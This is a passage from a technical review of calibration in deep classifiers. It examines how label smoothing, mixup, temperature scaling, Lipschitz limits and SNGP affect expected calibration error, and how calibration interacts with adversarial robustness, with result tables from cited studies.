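If $\|\theta\|$ and $\sigma$ are both 1 and there are twice as many examples as dimensions, the right factor is also 2/3, so mixup with $\alpha=1$ corrects the confidence almost perfectly. If there are a thousand examples per dimension, the right factor is 0.999, so mixup makes a well-calibrated classifier underconfident. This agrees with two of the paper's theorems. Suitable mixup lowers the ECE when $p$ is comparable to $n$ (within certain limits) and raises it when $p/n$ is close to zero.

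Zhang and colleagues also trained fully connected networks of different widths and depths on CIFAR-10. Mixup reduced the ECE most in the larger networks, as the theory suggests. This supports the claim that model size matters, but not the claim that mixup only rescales, because a deep network can respond to mixup in ways that the linear classifier in the theory can't.

### Does the advantage survive temperature scaling?

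A fair comparison requires using each network's own best temperature, because differences in overall confidence can hide other differences between models. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks (2021)* therefore reports results both with and without temperature scaling.

In *Rethinking Calibration of Deep Neural Networks*, Wang, Feng and Zhang (2021) ran this comparison for label smoothing and for a penalty on the absolute values of the logits. They trained ResNet-32 networks five times on each dataset. The table gives the average ECE before and after temperature scaling.

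| Dataset | Ordinary, before | Ordinary, after | Smoothing, before | Smoothing, after | Logit penalty, before | Logit penalty, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 3.03% | 0.72% | 1.84% | 1.35% | 1.85% | 1.22% |
| CIFAR-10 | 6.43% | 0.95% | 2.72% | 2.54% | 2.93% | 2.71% |
| CIFAR-100 | 19.53% | 1.35% | 2.27% | 1.37% | 8.07% | 3.92% |

Before temperature scaling, both methods beat ordinary training on every dataset. After scaling, ordinary training had the lowest ECE on SVHN and CIFAR-10 and practically tied with label smoothing on CIFAR-100. The regularised networks even had an advantage in this comparison, because Wang and colleagues chose each method's strength by its ECE on the test images.

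The direct penalty on the logits gave nearly the same ECE as label smoothing on SVHN and CIFAR-10. This is good evidence that smaller logits produced most of the initial gain on those datasets. The best smoothing strength rose from 0.01 on SVHN, where accuracy was about 95%, to 0.09 on CIFAR-100, where accuracy was about 64%. Wang and colleagues conclude that these methods mainly match the average confidence to the accuracy.

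But label smoothing must have done more than rescale the logits. If it had only divided them by a constant, temperature scaling would have given both networks the same ECE. After temperature scaling, the smoothed CIFAR-10 network still had more than twice the ECE of the unsmoothed one, and was still overconfident on the images about which it was least certain.

To find out why, Wang and colleagues recorded the epoch after which the network always classified each training image correctly. Images learned late are probably harder. With ordinary training, the largest logits covered a wide range and differed somewhat between images learned early and late. Label smoothing and the logit penalty compressed them into a narrow range, with little difference between early and late images. Dividing every logit by one temperature can't restore information about difficulty that the logits no longer contain.

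They also tried the opposite approach, a loss that gives extra weight to images the network already classifies confidently. It usually made the networks more overconfident, but after temperature scaling it gave a lower ECE than cross-entropy on both CIFAR datasets. They didn't measure Lipschitz constants, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that good calibration after temperature scaling requires small logits.

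This comparison doesn't cover the other four methods, and the evidence on mixup conflicts. *Tailoring Mixup to Data for Calibration (2023)* cites earlier work in which temperature scaling could worsen calibration with mixup. By contrast, *On the Limitations of Temperature Scaling for Distributions with Overlaps (2023)* reports that on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN with label noise, temperature scaling hardly changed the calibration of mixup networks and couldn't make ordinarily trained networks as well calibrated. Noisy labels may explain the disagreement, because a network needs lower confidence only where classes overlap, and a single temperature lowers it everywhere.

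Small differences in ECE also deserve caution. *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues, 2019) found that the ranking of recalibration methods changed drastically with the choice of calibration measure. *h-calibration* (2025) adds that methods that work by reducing overfitting or overconfidence have no guaranteed link to measures of calibration error.

### Ranking right answers above wrong ones

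A network can have a low ECE even if its confidence is no higher on the predictions that are more likely to be correct. Suppose a test set has equal numbers of easy and hard images, and a network classifies all of the easy ones correctly but only half of the hard ones. If it gives every prediction a confidence of 0.75, its ECE is zero, but the confidence can't separate easy images from hard ones. If it gives the easy images 1.0 and the hard ones 0.6, its ECE is 0.05, but someone could use the confidence to set the hard images aside.

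With two classes, temperature scaling can't change this ranking, because dividing every margin by the same number keeps them in the same order. With more classes, it can swap some images in the ranking, even though the order of their logit margins stays the same. For example, suppose one image's top logit leads a single close rival by 1, and another's leads nine rivals by 3. The first image has the higher confidence at $T=1$ (0.73 versus 0.69), but the second does at $T=0.5$ (0.98 versus 0.88).

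Label smoothing does more damage to the ranking. Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, tested whether users could reject errors by their low confidence. Across a range of large-scale tasks and architectures, networks trained with smoothing were consistently worse at this. The reason is visible in the gradient of the loss. Let $\pi$ be the probability that the network's prediction for a certain kind of image is right. Compared with ordinary cross-entropy, smoothing adds an average of

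$$\varepsilon\Big(\pi-\frac1K\Big)$$

to the gradient of the largest logit, which pushes that logit down. With ten classes and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the push is 0.089 for images that the network gets right 99% of the time but only 0.04 for images that it gets right half the time. Smoothing therefore holds back the confidence of correct predictions more than that of mistakes.

Other methods also have this problem. *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) found that most calibration methods are useless or harmful for detecting misclassified images, and *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports the same problem for most methods of estimating confidence. Adversarial training may be an exception, because Grabinski and colleagues found that the confidence of robust models can help to reject wrong predictions. A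 lower ECE alone wouldn't show this benefit, and smaller logits alone are unlikely to explain it.

### Setting the constant directly

In the most direct recent test of the Lipschitz constant itself, Chiron and colleagues trained versions of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with different proven upper limits $L$ on the constant. The attack in the table is AutoAttack with an L2 size of 0.5, and certified accuracy is for an L2 radius of 36/255, about 0.14.

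| Limit on the constant | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy | ECE | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.1% | −23.0 points | 23.0% | 47.5% | 55.9% |
| 4 | 78.2% | −13.5 points | 13.5% | 51.8% | 62.1% |
| 16 | 85.5% | −3.2 points | 3.2% | 46.1% | 47.2% |
| 32 | 86.7% | +1.5 points | 1.6% | 41.9% | 30.8% |
| 128 | 88.6% | +5.5 points | 5.5% | 32.8% | 0.8% |

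Lowering the limit on the Lipschitz constant from 128 to 32 improved calibration, but lowering it further made calibration much worse. A network with a small limit can't produce a large difference between its logits over a short distance, so it can't be confident even where it should be. Among these networks, certified robustness was best at a limit of 4, far below the best limit for calibration.

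They also rescaled the logits of the network with a limit of 1 after training it. Its ECE was lowest when they multiplied the logits by about 1.85, not by 32. Although rescaling has a similar effect on the ECE to changing the limit during training, the two aren't interchangeable, because rescaling changes only the network's confidence, while changing the limit alters what it learns and how accurate it becomes.

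The LiST training method uses temperature scaling to choose the limit on the Lipschitz constant. After each epoch, it fits a temperature on a held-out tenth of the training images and divides the limit by that temperature. On CIFAR-10, starting limits from 0.01 to 10 all ended at about 35, within 3% of one another. With only 1,000 CIFAR-10 training images, the limit settled at 5.2 and accuracy at 53%. The constant that gives good calibration therefore depends on the amount of data as well as the dataset and network.

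LiST reached an ECE of 0.8% with 86.6% accuracy and 34.5% certified accuracy. Chiron and colleagues then required wider margins during training by subtracting 3 from the correct logit before computing the loss. This version had an ECE of 1.2% with 76.9% accuracy and 63.1% certified accuracy. Two networks can therefore be almost equally well calibrated but have very different values of $M/L$, so this ratio doesn't determine calibration either.

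The comparison doesn't show that limiting the Lipschitz constant calibrates networks better than temperature scaling does, because Chiron and colleagues deliberately left all their ordinary networks unscaled. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, temperature scaling brought the calibration error of all five CIFAR-10 networks below 1% without reducing accuracy. LiST was about six percentage points less accurate than ordinary training, but it provided certified robustness. The comparison also used ResNet-18, and Chiron and colleagues leave other kinds of architecture to future work.

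### Limiting slopes from below as well

A stronger claim about smoothness concerns images unlike any in the training set. An ordinary last layer can become more confident as an input moves further from the decision boundary, even if the input ends up far from all the training images. *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (Liu et al., 2020) proposes SNGP, a method intended to make confidence fall with distance from the training data.

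SNGP requires the hidden layers, written $h$, to satisfy a bi-Lipschitz condition:

$$a\,\|u-v\| \;\le\; \|h(u)-h(v)\| \;\le\; b\,\|u-v\| , \qquad a>0 .$$

The left side, which the ordinary Lipschitz condition lacks, stops the network from mapping very different images to the same point, where the last layer couldn't separate them. SNGP limits the spectral norms of the hidden layers and replaces the last layer with an approximate Gaussian process, a model whose uncertainty grows away from the training data. A common approximation for two classes divides the logit difference $m$ by $\sqrt{1+\pi v/8}$, where $v$ is the variance of that difference. With $m=4$, the confidence falls from 0.98 at zero variance to 0.79 at a variance of 20. The divisor acts like a separate temperature for each image, unlike the single temperature used in ordinary temperature scaling.

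In a residual network, limiting the slope from above can also limit it from below. If a block computes $x+g(x)$ and $g$ has a Lipschitz constant of at most $c<1$, the block changes every distance by a factor between $1-c$ and $1+c$. Liu and colleagues tested SNGP on image and language tasks with ResNet and BERT, a language model. It was competitive with an ensemble of networks in accuracy, calibration and the detection of unfamiliar inputs, and did better than other single-network methods. *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness (2022)* extends the work and again identifies smooth representations as important for good uncertainty estimates.

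These results support the method as a whole, but they don't show how much the Lipschitz condition contributes alone, because the method changes the hidden layers and the last layer together. The guarantee is also loose in deep networks. With ten blocks and $c=0.5$, it allows distances to be scaled by any factor between 0.001 and 58, so two equally distant pairs of images could end up at very different distances. No continuous network can keep all images apart while reducing 3,072 pixel values to a few hundred features. The lower limit can therefore hold only on a smaller set, such as realistic images, and the 2022 paper assumes that the data lie on a surface of much lower dimension.

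None of the five training methods imposes a lower limit. Label smoothing may even work against one, because it clusters images of the same class more tightly in the hidden layers. Lowering the Lipschitz constant through label smoothing therefore doesn't bring a network closer to meeting the condition that SNGP needs.

### Calibration under attack

Temperature scaling can correct most overconfidence on unaltered images, but it may be unable to under attack. With $K$ classes, a network's confidence in its predicted class is never below $1/K$ at any temperature, and the ECE is never smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy. Chiron and colleagues' ordinary network had 0.3% accuracy under the L2 attack of size 0.5. With ten classes, its ECE on those attacked images must be at least 9.7%, even if it gives all classes equal probability. With adversarial training, accuracy under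 the same attack was 61.9%, so good calibration is possible. A higher $M/L$ can therefore help calibration under attack by preventing errors that no change of scale could correct.

The Lipschitz constant also becomes more meaningful once a network is calibrated, because calibration fixes the scale of the logits. An attacker may change the confidence without changing the predicted class. With two classes, a margin of 2 gives a confidence of 0.88. If $L=4$, a change of L2 size 0.14 can move the margin by at most 0.8, so the confidence must stay between 0.77 and 0.94. If $L=128$, the same change could move the margin by up to 26, which is too much to usefully limit the confidence.

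*Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks (2025)* uses limits of this kind in conformal prediction, which gives a set of possible classes instead of one confidence value. Held-out data determine how large the sets must be to contain the correct class at a chosen rate. A Lipschitz limit bounds how far an attack can shift each class's score, so the method can enlarge the sets to allow for this. Constraining the network during training makes the limit tighter and the calculation fast.

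Poor calibration can also make a network look more robust than it is. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness (2024)* found that correcting the temperature of highly overconfident models before attacking them greatly reduced their measured robustness. Changing the temperature doesn't change the true distance to the nearest adversarial example, so the extreme logits must have weakened the attacks. This correction worked less well on models with extremely low confidence, for which the paper also tried another way of choosing the temperature. The methods it tested include ASCC, an adversarial training method for text, so the size of the effect may differ for image classifiers.
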